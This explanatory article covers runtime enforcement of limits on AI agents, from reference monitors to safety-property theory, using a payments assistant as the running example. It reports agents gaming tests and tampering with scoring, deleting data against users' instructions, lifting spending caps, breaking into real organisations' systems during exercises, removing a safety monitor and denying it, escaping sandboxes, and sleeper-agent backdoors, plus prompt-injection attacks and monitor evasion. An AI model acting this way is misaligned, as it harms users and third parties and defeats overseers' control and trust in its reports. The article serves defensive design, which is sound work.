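# Enforcing limits on AI systems at runtime, and what it would take to prove that a system cannot do something

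## What an AI agent is and how its actions can be limited

An AI agent is an AI model together with the software that turns the model's outputs into actions, such as sending a message, running a program or moving money. The model is usually a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Developers can limit an agent's actions by training the model not to attempt forbidden ones, or by surrounding it with software and hardware that block them whatever the model produces. The second approach comes from computer security, where researchers have worked on how to run untrusted programs since at least the early 1970s. This approach can also make it possible to prove mathematically that a particular event cannot happen, although any such proof depends on assumptions about the machinery and the world around the model.

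### How a model's output becomes an effect

Brooker, an engineer who works on agent safety at Amazon Web Services (AWS), defines an agent in *Agent Safety is a Box* as something that "runs models and tools in a loop to achieve a goal". A tool here is ordinary software that writes a file, makes a payment or starts a 3D printer. Brooker points out that a language model changes nothing outside itself except through these tools.

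The loop works the same way at the main providers. The developer's application sends the model a user's message and a list of available tools, with each tool's name and inputs described. The model replies with either ordinary text or a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs, for example a payment tool with a recipient and an amount. The application reads the request, runs the tool and sends the result back to the model as new input. This repeats until the model gives a final answer instead of another request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says, "The model never runs anything on its own." OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same loop in five steps and tells developers that they must execute each call themselves. Its code samples include a function that sends an email. A single reply can contain several calls, so the application has to handle each one.

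In this loop, an *action* is the model's structured request for something to happen, and an *effect* is the change outside the agent that results from it. For example, a request to pay 400 euros is an action, and its effect occurs only when the bank moves the money. Ordinary software, which a developer can inspect and change, sits between the two.

### The payments assistant

Agents that handle private mail and money are already consumer products. In *Consumer AI Agents Put the Subscription Economy on Notice* (October 2026), the payments news site PYMNTS described agents gaining access to inboxes, browsers and payment accounts. A month later, *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (Bonk, 2026) reported on Wallet, a feature that lets ChatGPT's agents make purchases for the user.

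Imagine an assistant of this sort that reads and sends email and transfers money. Its user lays down three prohibitions:

1. No more than 1,000 euros to any one recipient per day.
2. Nothing from the confidential folder reaches an unapproved recipient.
3. Nothing is sent after the user revokes access.

The three rules look alike on paper but need different enforcement mechanisms. To apply the payment cap, software has to remember what the assistant has already paid that day. The folder rule concerns where information ends up, and a confidential figure can travel in an attachment, a paraphrase or the reference line of a bank transfer. The revocation rule depends on the order of events, which makes it harder to apply if an email is already queued when the user presses the button. The cap and the revocation rule are safety properties, which means they state that something bad never happens,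 and any violation can be located at a definite point in the record of events. Whether the folder rule is also a safety property depends on what "reaches" means.

### Where a gate can stand

A *gate* is a component that receives each proposed action before it happens and allows, blocks or changes it. The precise rules it applies are its *policy*. Developers can put a gate at several points in the loop.

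The nearest point at which an agent's actions can be limited is inside its own software. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, lets developers attach a check to an event called PreToolUse. According to Anthropic, the check runs before a tool call executes and can block it.

A gate can also stand between the agent and its tools, on machinery outside the control of the agent's code. AWS has offered one to all its customers since March 2026 (*Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available*, 2026). Every tool request goes through a gateway, which checks it against the policy before giving access to the tool. In Brooker's example, the policy permits a refund only when the amount is below 500, and network settings stop the agent from sending data anywhere except through the gateway. Some rules can also take account of earlier actions. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*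 gives the example of a running total that must stay under a budget. These rules only cover a single session, so the payments assistant would need a record that carries over between sessions. Without one, two sessions on the same day could each pay out 1,000 euros.

At an even lower level, a gate can monitor the requests that programs make to the operating system when they open a file or send data over a network. *Tether* (2026) describes such a gate for agents that type commands into a terminal. A payment request includes the recipient and amount, but the effects of a terminal command are much harder to tell from its text. The gate therefore observes the operating-system calls and infers simpler actions from them, such as "read", "copy" and "upload".

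The right position for a gate depends on where the tool runs. Anthropic runs web search, web page retrieval and some code execution on its own servers, and the developer's application usually gets no notice of a call until it has finished. In those cases, a gate inside the application is too late to block the call. This matters for the folder rule because the address of a requested web page can carry confidential text to the site's owner.

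### Three meanings of "cannot"

Suppose a company tells its customers that its payments assistant cannot pay anyone more than 1,000 euros in a day. The company might mean that the model lacks the skill to do it, that developers have trained or instructed the model to refuse, or that the system around the model would block the payment even if the model requested it. These claims need different evidence and fail in different ways. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) makes much the same distinctions in a framework for arguing that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It names the three categories inability, trustworthiness and control, and adds a fourth, deference, in which people rely on the judgement of credible AI advisers.

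To show inability, testers design tasks that stand in for the dangerous activity, train the model on them as thoroughly as they can, and find that it still fails. The argument is meant to hold even if someone put the model on an unmonitored server. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that developers would begin with inability arguments and need others once their systems crossed dangerous capability thresholds. The argument cannot be made for the payments assistant, because a model that can request a payment of 900 euros can also request one of 1,100.

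Trustworthiness rests on consistent good behaviour in a wide range of tests. Clymer and colleagues note that test results may mislead, because conditions in use may differ from those in testing and some inputs that trigger bad behaviour may be too rare for testers to find. Telling a model about a limit can also fail to constrain it. PYMNTS's *Researchers Trick AI Agents Into Transferring User Funds* (2026) reports tests at Cornell Tech and Yale in which nine out of ten frontier models bypassed users' policies and lifted spending caps.

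Under control, the model may have the skill and may behave badly, but the effect still does not happen. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), by researchers from Google, NVIDIA and several universities and security groups, treats the model as an untrusted component and requires the system to block prohibited actions, whether they come from an attacker's manipulation, an error or a misaligned goal. This enforced sense of "cannot" is the subject here, and it describes the whole system more than the model inside it. The payments assistant's model could still send the money if it were connected to a different payment tool with no gate in front of it.

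### The reference monitor

The gate has a precursor in work for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, including some who could write and run their own programs. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports an expert panel's conclusions on how to do this safely. The panel assumed a malicious user with legitimate access to the machine. Keeping outsiders out would not stop such a user, so the defence had to be in whatever controlled the running of programs.

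Its central idea was the *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use another program, a piece of data or a device against a list of what the user may do. Anderson pictured the list as a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each thing it might use, and the permitted operations, such as "read" or "write", in each cell. This table can handle part of the payments assistant's policy, since clearing the assistant's row revokes its access. It can't handle the payment cap, because no cell records how much the assistant has paid out today, or the folder rule, because permission to read a file doesn't restrict where its contents go next.

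Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that carries out the checks:

- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter gives no protection.
- It must always be invoked. If some programs run without the check, they become part of the security machinery and have to meet the same standards.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that it works correctly in all cases.

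The report applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 computer with its operating system GCOS III. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs relied on the operating system for essential functions such as input and output, and it ran mostly with that confinement switched off, so the check was not always in force. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because it had between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many for a complete analysis. On tampering, Anderson noted only that several exercises in breaking into the system had succeeded.

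The same requirements apply to agents. The payments assistant must be unable to edit the policy or the day's payment record, and every route by which it could send money or messages must pass through the gate, a condition that security engineers call complete mediation. *Agenra* (2026) describes a gate that lets the agent propose tool calls but not change the policy, alter the gate's stored values or issue approvals. The gate's checking core is written in Lean, a language for writing both software and machine-checked proofs about that software. *Tether* notes that many production agents use a second language model to review commands before they run. Such a reviewer may catch many bad commands, but it fails the size requirement because nobody can analyse a large language model completely, so it is not a reference monitor in Anderson's sense.

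Even a gate that meets all three requirements depends on things outside it. Anderson listed reliable identification of users, physical security, protected communications and working hardware. *Agenra* gives a more modern example, in which attackers have taken over an address directory, so the gate correctly applies its rule to the wrong address. Everything that the guarantee depends on but the proof does not cover is called the *trusted base*.

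### Testing and proof

In Anderson's day, the usual way to test whether a gate worked in all cases was to hire a "tiger team" to break in. Every such attempt that the panel knew of had succeeded. Anderson argued that if one had failed, the only safe conclusion would have been that the system's security was unknown, because the result depended so heavily on the team's skill.

At about the same time, the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra argued more generally that testing can be used "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show ...". His example, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (Dijkstra, 1970), was a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit numbers. Trying all 2<sup>54</sup> possible multiplications, at some tens of microseconds each, would take more than 10,000 years. Testers can therefore try only a sample, which may miss whole classes of critical cases. Dijkstra's remedy was to look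 inside the mechanism and reason from its structure.

Testing every case is also impractical for the payment cap, even with only three payments to one recipient. Each payment of up to 1,000 euros can be any of 100,000 amounts in whole cents, which makes 10<sup>15</sup> possible sequences. Testing them all at a million sequences a second would take about 32 years, and a fourth payment would multiply that time by 100,000.

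A short proof covers the same cases. Let *t* be the gate's running total of euros paid to a recipient today, starting at 0. When the model requests a payment of *a* euros, the gate checks whether *t* + *a* ≤ 1,000. If so, it adds *a* to *t* and passes the payment on. If not, it blocks the payment and leaves *t* unchanged. Suppose *t* is at most 1,000 before a request. If the payment passes the check, the new total is *t* + *a*, which is at most 1,000. If it fails, the total doesn't change. Either way, *t* is still at most 1,000. Since *t* starts at 0, it stays within the limit after any number of requests, regardless of which model made them or why.

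The argument proves a fact about *t*, the gate's running total, which can differ from the money actually paid. Suppose the model requests a payment of minus 500 euros. The gate would lower its total by 500, and if the bank ignored the request, the assistant could go on to pay out 1,500 euros with every line of the proof still true. The gate therefore has to reject negative amounts, or the proof has to assume that they never occur. The addition must also be exact. On a computer that stores numbers in a fixed number of digits, a huge amount can make the sum wrap round to a small one and pass the check. Dijkstra advised stating at the outset which properties of the arithmetic a proof relies on. The proof should also state what it assumes about the clock that decides when a new day begins, and that it assumes no payment bypasses the gate.

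Unlike a test, which covers only the cases that someone tried, a proof covers every case that its assumptions allow. Engineers with a proof still need tests, because only tests against the real bank, clock and mail server can show whether those assumptions hold.

To justify saying that the payments assistant cannot break its prohibitions, a developer must first decide whether to rely on enforced limits at all. The developer then writes each prohibition in terms a machine can check, chooses which part of the system to prove things about, builds the gate, proves that it works, and closes the routes around it. Next, the developer must connect the proof to what happens to recipients and money in the real world. Finally, someone, preferably not the developer, must judge whether the developer has justified the word "cannot".

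## Why put the limit outside the model

Nobody has a method for verifying which goals a model has learned. Developers can train a model to behave well, test it, read its written reasoning and study its internal computations, but none of this establishes what it will do in an untested situation. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) argues for enforced limits for this reason. It cites experiments in which "sleeper agents", models that researchers had given a hidden harmful behaviour, kept that behaviour through standard safety training. In other experiments, a model's written reasoning did not match how it had reached its answer. Defences that treat the model as hostile from the start made attacks succeed less often but did not stop them all.

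### A limit that assumes nothing about the model

Moon and Varshney rank safety claims by the situations they cover. Test results rank lowest, and training can at best support a claim about a stated range of inputs. A claim about every action the model could request is stronger than either, and they argue that no method that works on the model itself can establish it. A gate can, because it checks each request regardless of why the model made it. For example, the proof of the payment cap still holds if the developer switches to a far more capable model.

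Other branches of engineering have long used fail-safes of this kind. When operators lose active control of a nuclear reactor, gravity drops the control rods. A relief valve opens at a set pressure, whatever caused the pressure to rise. Memory protection in a computer keeps programs apart regardless of what any of them attempts. Of Moon and Varshney's three examples, memory protection is the closest to limiting an AI agent, because a hostile program, unlike steam, may search for another way out. It is also the least reassuring example, because it can have flaws. They mention Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux operating system that let programs gain powers they should not have had and went undiscovered for nearly a decade.

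Brooker adds a reason specific to agents. People want agents because they find ways past obstacles that would stop ordinary software, and a limit inside the agent has to restrain that same flexibility. In Brooker's example, a shop's gate allows one refund per order, for no more than the purchase price, so total refunds can never exceed total sales, whatever text an attacker puts in front of the agent. Brooker accepts that training and careful prompting make agents more successful at their tasks, but thinks they are not enough for safety.

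A limit in the prompt has further weaknesses, and Lambert (2026), in *Ensuring proper AI security controls*, describes deciding not to rely on one when building a personal assistant. An instruction is a small addition to everything the model learned in training. It can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space, and the model may read a later remark as cancelling it. Lambert attributes these weaknesses to the control being in the same place as the thing it controls.

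### How often current agents misbehave

Enforced limits would be unnecessary if trained behaviour were reliable enough. Some of the most recent evidence on its reliability comes from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the company launched in December 2026. One of its benchmarks measures the share of runs in which agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose and crossing a boundary (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). One agent, asked to free up space in a shared store, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using.

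Of the 20 models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, in 62.8%. The newer Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%. So the choice of model matters a great deal, and someone who prefers to rely on training could reasonably expect the best rate to keep falling.

But even a model that rarely cheats is likely to do so over many runs. Suppose that it cheats in 0.8% of runs and that the runs are independent. The probability that it never cheats in 100 runs is 0.992<sup>100</sup>, or about 0.45, so the chance of at least one cheat is about 55%. To bring that down to 1%, the rate per run would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000. To demonstrate that rate with 95% confidence, testers would need about 30,000 runs without a single cheat, and the result would apply only to tasks like the ones they had tested.

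These figures don't predict how often the payments assistant will cheat. Scenarios designed to reveal cheating probably offer more opportunities for it than ordinary work does, which would make the score too high. The score also averages over scenarios. A model could score 0.8% by cheating in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24, and a user whose work resembled that scenario would see far more cheating than the average. Runs in real use also aren't independent, because the same flaw can recur whenever the same task comes up. Gray Swan has a separate benchmark for attacks in which outsiders hide instructions in the material an agent reads.

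Cheating on a file-storage task is also different from breaking a spending limit. Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the argument that the first is a warning of the second. That is plausible, but Gray Swan's score does not measure it. Tests by AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, are closer to the spending-limit case because they count actions that the rules explicitly prohibit or that go outside the permitted scope. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat. A language model reviewed the records and may have missed some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds.

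The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that in AISI's tests GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, while Claude Mythos Preview acknowledged the rules and made exceptions for itself. AISI warned that even if the rate of cheating stayed the same, more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

Outside tests, agents have destroyed data after their users told them not to. In February 2026, by Lambert's account, an agent running on the OpenClaw software began mass-deleting the emails of Summer Yue, who works on AI at Meta, and continued after she told it to stop. Two months later, a company founder said a programming agent had deleted the firm's production database and all its backups with a single request to a cloud provider. Lambert thinks a check in the surrounding software would have prevented both incidents.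 That is right only if the agents had no other way to reach the mailbox or the cloud provider.

Nobody knows how common such cases are. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* gathers 3,607 public reports of misbehaving agents, 622 of which a language model classed as destructive actions. The collection can show that the problem recurs, but not how often, because nobody has verified these users' accounts and there is no count of the sessions in which nothing went wrong.

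### A limit that existed only in the instructions

Anthropic's own tests provide a clear recent example of the difference between stating a limit and enforcing one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that Anthropic believed were sealed off. In each exercise, the model had to retrieve hidden information from another machine on a fictional network. The model was told in its prompt that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises.

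Neither company noticed until July 2026, when Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a model had entered real systems. In the most serious case, the model gained access to a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, it published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic had reached two of the affected organisations by then, and neither had detected the intrusion. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, in records that its first search had missed.

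The models responded differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 noted early on that its plan would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned that everything around it was simulated after all. An unreleased research model eventually concluded its target was real and stopped.

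Anthropic at first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since the models had received false information. In September, after a longer investigation, it withdrew that judgement and attributed the behaviour to recklessness in pursuit of the task and to biased reasoning, in which the models read the evidence in whatever way let them continue. When investigators replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run, the model went ahead even when given stronger hints that the internet was real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model's decision to stop may have been luck, because it continued the attack in most replays.

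In a recreation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and its successors Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic is cautious about these figures because the recreation was a simulation, so a model that said it was in a simulation was correct. Another reason not to apply the figures to everyday use is that the exercises instructed the models to attack something and ran them without the filters Anthropic adds to released products. Those filters would have blocked the three main incidents.

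Anthropic believes that proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents. This supports enforced limits because blocking the connection works equally well whether a model is mistaken, reckless or lying. Isolation would also have worked better than using another model as a monitor. When Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads a model's reasoning, the monitor missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

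The incidents also count against relying on enforcement alone. The people running the exercises believed that they had an enforced limit, but once the network was open, only the models' judgement could keep them out of strangers' computers. Anthropic agrees, calling secure infrastructure one of several necessary layers and arguing that Claude should behave well when the other layers fail.

A limit that is actually in place can also fail. Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. So the claim that an enforced limit does not weaken as models improve needs qualifying. Greater capability does not help a model get past the payment cap's arithmetic check, but it may well make the model better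 at finding a way around the gate. Moon and Varshney's guarantee assumes that no such way exists.

### What a gate cannot judge

Even a perfect gate leaves much of what people want from an assistant unchecked. Moon and Varshney exclude truthfulness and the avoidance of deception from the scope of their method, which can use only the requested action, its inputs and the state of the system. The payments assistant's gate can check whether 900 euros is within a limit, but not whether the assistant summarised a supplier's email accurately, whether the invoice is genuine, or whether paying it now is a good idea.

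Tight limits also block things that the user wants. If a 1,400-euro deposit on a flat is due tonight, the cap stops the payment, and the user may lose the flat. Lambert accepted a similar drawback in a design where every tool that can change something waits for the user's approval. A new tool is treated as one of these unless its description marks it as read-only. As a result, the assistant can't change anything while its owner is asleep or busy. Limits like these clearly reduce the useful work an assistant can do, but how much they reduce it in practice has to be measured.

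Rules also fail in situations their writers did not foresee. The revocation rule forbids the assistant to send anything once the user has withdrawn access. Suppose the assistant has just ordered the wrong goods, and the user withdraws access before the cancellation email goes out. The gate will block that email just as it would block a fraudulent one. A person who understood why the user had set the rule would at least ask the user whether to send the cancellation.

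The fullest recent statement of this view of judgement is OpenAI's October 2026 revision of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to handle cases their instructions don't address. Constantin's (2026) *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* reports that most of the rules are defaults that users and developers can change, with firm limits only where people need protection.

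The Spec limits how far a model may act on its own judgement. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on two opposite mistakes. A model that follows instructions only literally fails "in the cases its users or governors did not fully anticipate", while one that privately decides what a person really wants replaces that person's judgement with its own. OpenAI says the model should raise what the user may have overlooked and leave the decision to the user. For example, if someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. A gate could not do this with a rule about recipients and amounts.

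Other parts of the Spec address gaps in written rules. It tells models not to get around a prohibition by delegating the task or acting indirectly. A payments assistant that followed this rule would not split 2,000 euros between two accounts belonging to the same person, but a gate that treats each account as a separate recipient would let both payments through. The Spec also tells models to treat the side effects of their actions as real, even when a task looks like a simulation, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. Had the models in Anthropic's exercises followed that rule, they would have shown restraint.

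The weak point of this approach is that models may not follow such rules. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets boundaries and trains its models to respect them. Even the Spec's firm limits therefore depend on training unless something outside the model enforces them. OpenAI acknowledges that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Constantin notes that a week before publishing it, the company disclosed that one of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so. Mowshowitz thinks the Spec is solid overall but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about difficult cases.

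### Whether the two cover different harms

These positions can be reconciled by treating them as claims about different harms. Moon and Varshney say a gate can prevent an agent from sending data out of a network, making irreversible payments, destroying files, altering databases and tampering with monitoring equipment. Each of these actions happens at a boundary where software can intervene. Bad advice, flattery and lies do harm through what a person reads and believes, so preventing that harm depends on the model having good goals and judgement. Brooker makes a similar distinction between what agents do and what they say.

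This division fits many cases, including Anthropic's incidents, where the harm consisted of connections that a closed network would have blocked. It fits less well when a harmful action falls within the limits. Suppose a fraudster sends the payments assistant a 900-euro invoice every day. The gate passes each one, and after 30 days the user has lost 27,000 euros without the assistant ever violating the cap. The cap kept the loss below 1,000 euros a day, but only better judgement could have prevented it.

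The division also fails when a person has to approve an action. In Lambert's assistant, the server ensures that the operation it carries out is identical, byte for byte, to the one the user approved. But the user may have approved it because of something the assistant said. If the assistant describes a fraudster's account as the landlord's new one, the user's approval is genuine and the check works, but the money goes to the fraudster. An untruthful assistant can also persuade its user to raise the cap or approve a new recipient. In these cases, the gate's protection depends on the assistant being truthful, which the gate can't enforce.

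Anthropic's incidents give a reason to doubt that judgement and enforcement fail independently. If they did, a gate with a gap in 1% of runs and a model that misbehaved in 0.8% would fail together in only 0.008% of runs, or 1 in 12,500. In the incidents, the prompt's false statement that there was no internet access gave the models grounds for treating real systems as simulated, and Anthropic thinks that a correct statement might have changed their behaviour. The belief that a limit was in place therefore probably made the models' judgement worse when the limit was missing.

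Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, object to single safeguards on different grounds. In their example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit three rooms. Software can check in advance that the plan follows the caregiver's wishes and the building's rules. But a room may close for a clinical procedure after that check, and the safety of the robot's movements can be checked only while it moves. They therefore propose a separate check at each stage. If each check held with 99% probability, given that the earlier ones had held, all three would hold about 97% of the time. This is a good argument against a single early check, but it does not show that the model's own judgement is needed, since all three checks are outside the model.

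Enforced limits can therefore replace good goals only for harms that someone has described in advance as events a gate can recognise, and only while every route to those events passes through the gate. For the payments assistant, that covers paying one recipient more than 1,000 euros in a day and sending an email after the user has revoked access. A 0.8% failure rate would also be hardest to accept in these cases, because a bank transfer or a sent email is difficult to take back. The assistant still depends on the model to give honest advice and to judge whether a 900-euro payment is wise.

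## Writing a prohibition that can be enforced

A gate can enforce a prohibition only if it is written as a condition on events that software can observe, such as "never pay one recipient more than 1,000 euros in a day". No gate can enforce "every payment eventually gets a confirmation", because the gate has to act before the payment and the confirmation comes afterwards.

### Records and bad prefixes

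The theory starts from a *record*, the ordered list of everything that happens in a run. A rule divides all possible records into permitted and forbidden ones. Rules have to cover whole records because single actions often look harmless. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy point out in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) that neither a database read nor an email is suspicious by itself, but an email sent outside the company after the read may leak the data.

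A *bad prefix* is a beginning of a record that breaks the rule whatever happens next. For the cap, payments of 600 and 500 euros to one recipient on the same day form a bad prefix. A *safety property* is a rule under which every forbidden record has a bad prefix. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) states this formally. Let *P* be the set of permitted records, and let *σ<sub>i</sub>* be the first *i* entries of a record *σ*. Then *P* is a safety property if, for every *σ* outside *P*, there is some *i* such that no continuation of *σ<sub>i</sub>* lies in *P*. Records in this definition are infinite, so a run that ends is treated as repeating its last state forever.

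A *liveness property* requires something good to happen eventually. Formally, *P* is a liveness property if every finite beginning of a record has some continuation that lies in *P*. The confirmation rule is a liveness property because the confirmation could still arrive after any delay. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single records is the combination of a safety property and a liveness property. For example, "pay the invoice, and send no emails until then" combines the safety property that no email is sent before the payment with the liveness property that the payment eventually happens. A gate can block the early emails, but it can't make the assistant pay the invoice.

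### Why a gate cannot rely on later events

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) studied mechanisms, such as reference monitors and firewalls, that monitor a program's steps and stop it when it is about to break a rule. The paper showed that these mechanisms can enforce only safety properties, for three reasons. A monitor observes one run, so the rule must classify each run without reference to others. It has no information about the future, so it can't allow a violation on the chance that a later event will repair it. And it has to reject a forbidden run after a finite number of steps.

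The gate cannot enforce the confirmation rule because it must allow or block a payment before anyone can tell whether the confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment, the money has gone and the confirmation may never come. If it blocks the payment, it may have stopped one that would have been confirmed. Schneider gives a similar example from commerce. Once a seller has taken a customer's money, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except provide the service, but it cannot prevent the seller from doing nothing.

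Adding a deadline turns the confirmation rule into a safety property, since a record in which 24 hours pass without a confirmation is a bad prefix. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) describes monitors that combine ordinary safety rules with deadline rules. But detecting a missed deadline is easier than preventing one. Schneider noted that some safety properties are also impossible to enforce, because stopping a program doesn't stop the clock. If the deadline is measured in the assistant's own actions instead of hours, the gate can enforce it by allowing ten more actions after a payment and blocking the eleventh until the confirmation arrives.

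Reversing the order and requiring the confirmation first is often simpler. "No payment unless the user has already confirmed it" is a safety property, and the gate can check it from past events alone. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate whose rules all refer to the past in this way. A rule can require that something was true at the previous relevant event, that it happened at some earlier time, or that it has held continuously since an earlier event. In the paper's retail example, the gate allows an exchange of goods only if the customer has confirmed that exact exchange.

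### Holding actions back

Schneider's monitors could only let a program continue or stop it. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), Ligatti, Bauer and Walker showed that a monitor can enforce more rules if it can also hold actions back and insert them later. They call this kind of monitor an *edit automaton* and require it to be *sound*, which means that the outcome obeys the rule whatever the program attempts. A monitor could achieve this by blocking everything, so they also require it to be *transparent*, which means that it leaves runs that already obey the rule unchanged.

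An edit automaton tells the program that an action has succeeded but holds the action in a buffer, releasing the buffered actions once they form a permitted record. Under the confirmation rule, it would hold each payment until the confirmation arrived, so no money would move without one. This works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*, under which an infinite record is permitted exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are. On a permitted infinite record, the automaton therefore keeps reaching points where it can safely empty its buffer.

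If payments overlap, the monitor may never find a safe point, a moment when every payment so far has been confirmed. Suppose that each payment needs its own confirmation and that the assistant always makes a new payment before the previous one is confirmed. Every payment is eventually confirmed, so the infinite record is permitted, but some payment is always awaiting confirmation. Ligatti and colleagues show this for a program that opens and closes several resources.

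Holding back also fails when the next event depends on the outside world. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of an email, since a monitor can't pretend to send one and then wait for the reply. A payment has the same problem if the confirmation has to come from the recipient, who can't acknowledge receiving the money while the gate is holding it.

In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to AI agents and sort effects by how long they can wait. Changes to files can go into a private copy. A network request can wait if the agent can continue with a stand-in reply. If the agent needs the real reply, the gate has to decide at once. Hempel and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material that an agent reads. Attack success fell from 47.0% to 2.7%, and the agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as without the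 defence.

A stricter version that refused everything its policy could not approve stopped attacks about equally well, but completed only 42.7% of ordinary tasks. Holding actions back instead of refusing them therefore made the agent more useful without making it safer. By default, a language model decides whether to release each held action, and it can make mistakes. Hempel and colleagues guarantee that nothing takes effect before its release, but not that every release is correct.

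### Rules that compare several runs

Some rules are neither safety nor liveness properties because no one can tell from a single record whether a system obeys them. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, give the example of a limit on a system's average response time over all its runs. Whether one slow run is acceptable depends on how fast the others are. They call a rule about the whole set of a system's possible runs a *hyperproperty*.

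A monitor usually can't enforce secrecy by watching a single run, either. Suppose the payments assistant emails "yes" to a supplier who has asked for a higher price. If the assistant would have written "no" had a budget in the confidential folder been smaller, the email reveals something about that budget. To detect the leak, a monitor would have to compare the actual run with one in which the budget was different. The strictest secrecy rule, noninterference, requires that changing the secret never changes what an outsider can observe.

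A monitor can still prevent the leak by enforcing a stricter rule about single runs. In Schneider's example, the rule forbids a program from sending any message after it has read a file. Such a rule also blocks harmless messages.

### The exact boundary for a gate

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) works out exactly which rules a gate on an AI agent can enforce, using an email and payments assistant as the example. The gate receives each proposed action before it takes effect and can allow it, block it or substitute another. It decides based on the record of past effects, the proposed action and a fixed set of yes-or-no facts. The first part of the analysis assumes that these facts are always correct.

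Ray proves that a gate can enforce a rule soundly and transparently if and only if the rule is a safety property and a machine with the same kind of memory as the gate can tell bad prefixes from all other beginnings. The proof applies to any rule that permits at least one record.

If both conditions hold, the gate is straightforward to build. It runs the machine alongside the agent and blocks any action that would complete a bad prefix. The gate is sound because a record can violate a safety property only by containing a bad prefix, and blocking an action adds nothing to the record. It is transparent because a permitted record contains no bad prefix, so the gate never interferes with it.

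Conversely, any rule that a gate can enforce is a safety property. Suppose a gate enforces a rule that is not one. Then there is a forbidden record with no bad prefix, such as one payment followed by endless emails and no confirmation. The agent proposes these actions one at a time. At each step, the record including the proposed action is also the beginning of some permitted record, in which a confirmation comes later. Transparency requires the gate to allow that action in the permitted record, and the two records are identical up to that point, so the gate must allow it in the forbidden record too. The gate therefore allows the whole forbidden record, which contradicts soundness. Letting the gate make random decisions or substitute other actions does not help.

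The condition on memory follows because the gate itself can serve as the machine. It reads a sequence of actions and rejects the sequence at the first action it does not allow. Because the gate is sound and transparent, it rejects exactly the sequences that contain a bad prefix.

### Checking a rule in advance

Before using a rule, a developer may want to know whether it can ever block anything, since a rule that can't is probably a drafting mistake. Ray proves that no program can answer this for every rule in a sufficiently powerful rule language. A language is powerful enough if its rules can increase two counters, decrease them and test whether they are zero, because a rule can then imitate any computer program step by step. A developer could therefore write a rule that blocks something exactly when a given program halts, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program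 halts. The gate could still enforce such a rule one action at a time, but the developer may be unable to check in advance whether it can ever block anything.

Ray also describes a narrower class of rules for which the check always gives an answer. In this class, counters can only go up, and counters for different recipients can't affect one another. Each test compares one counter, plus the proposed amount if necessary, with a fixed number. The payment cap and the revocation rule belong to this class.

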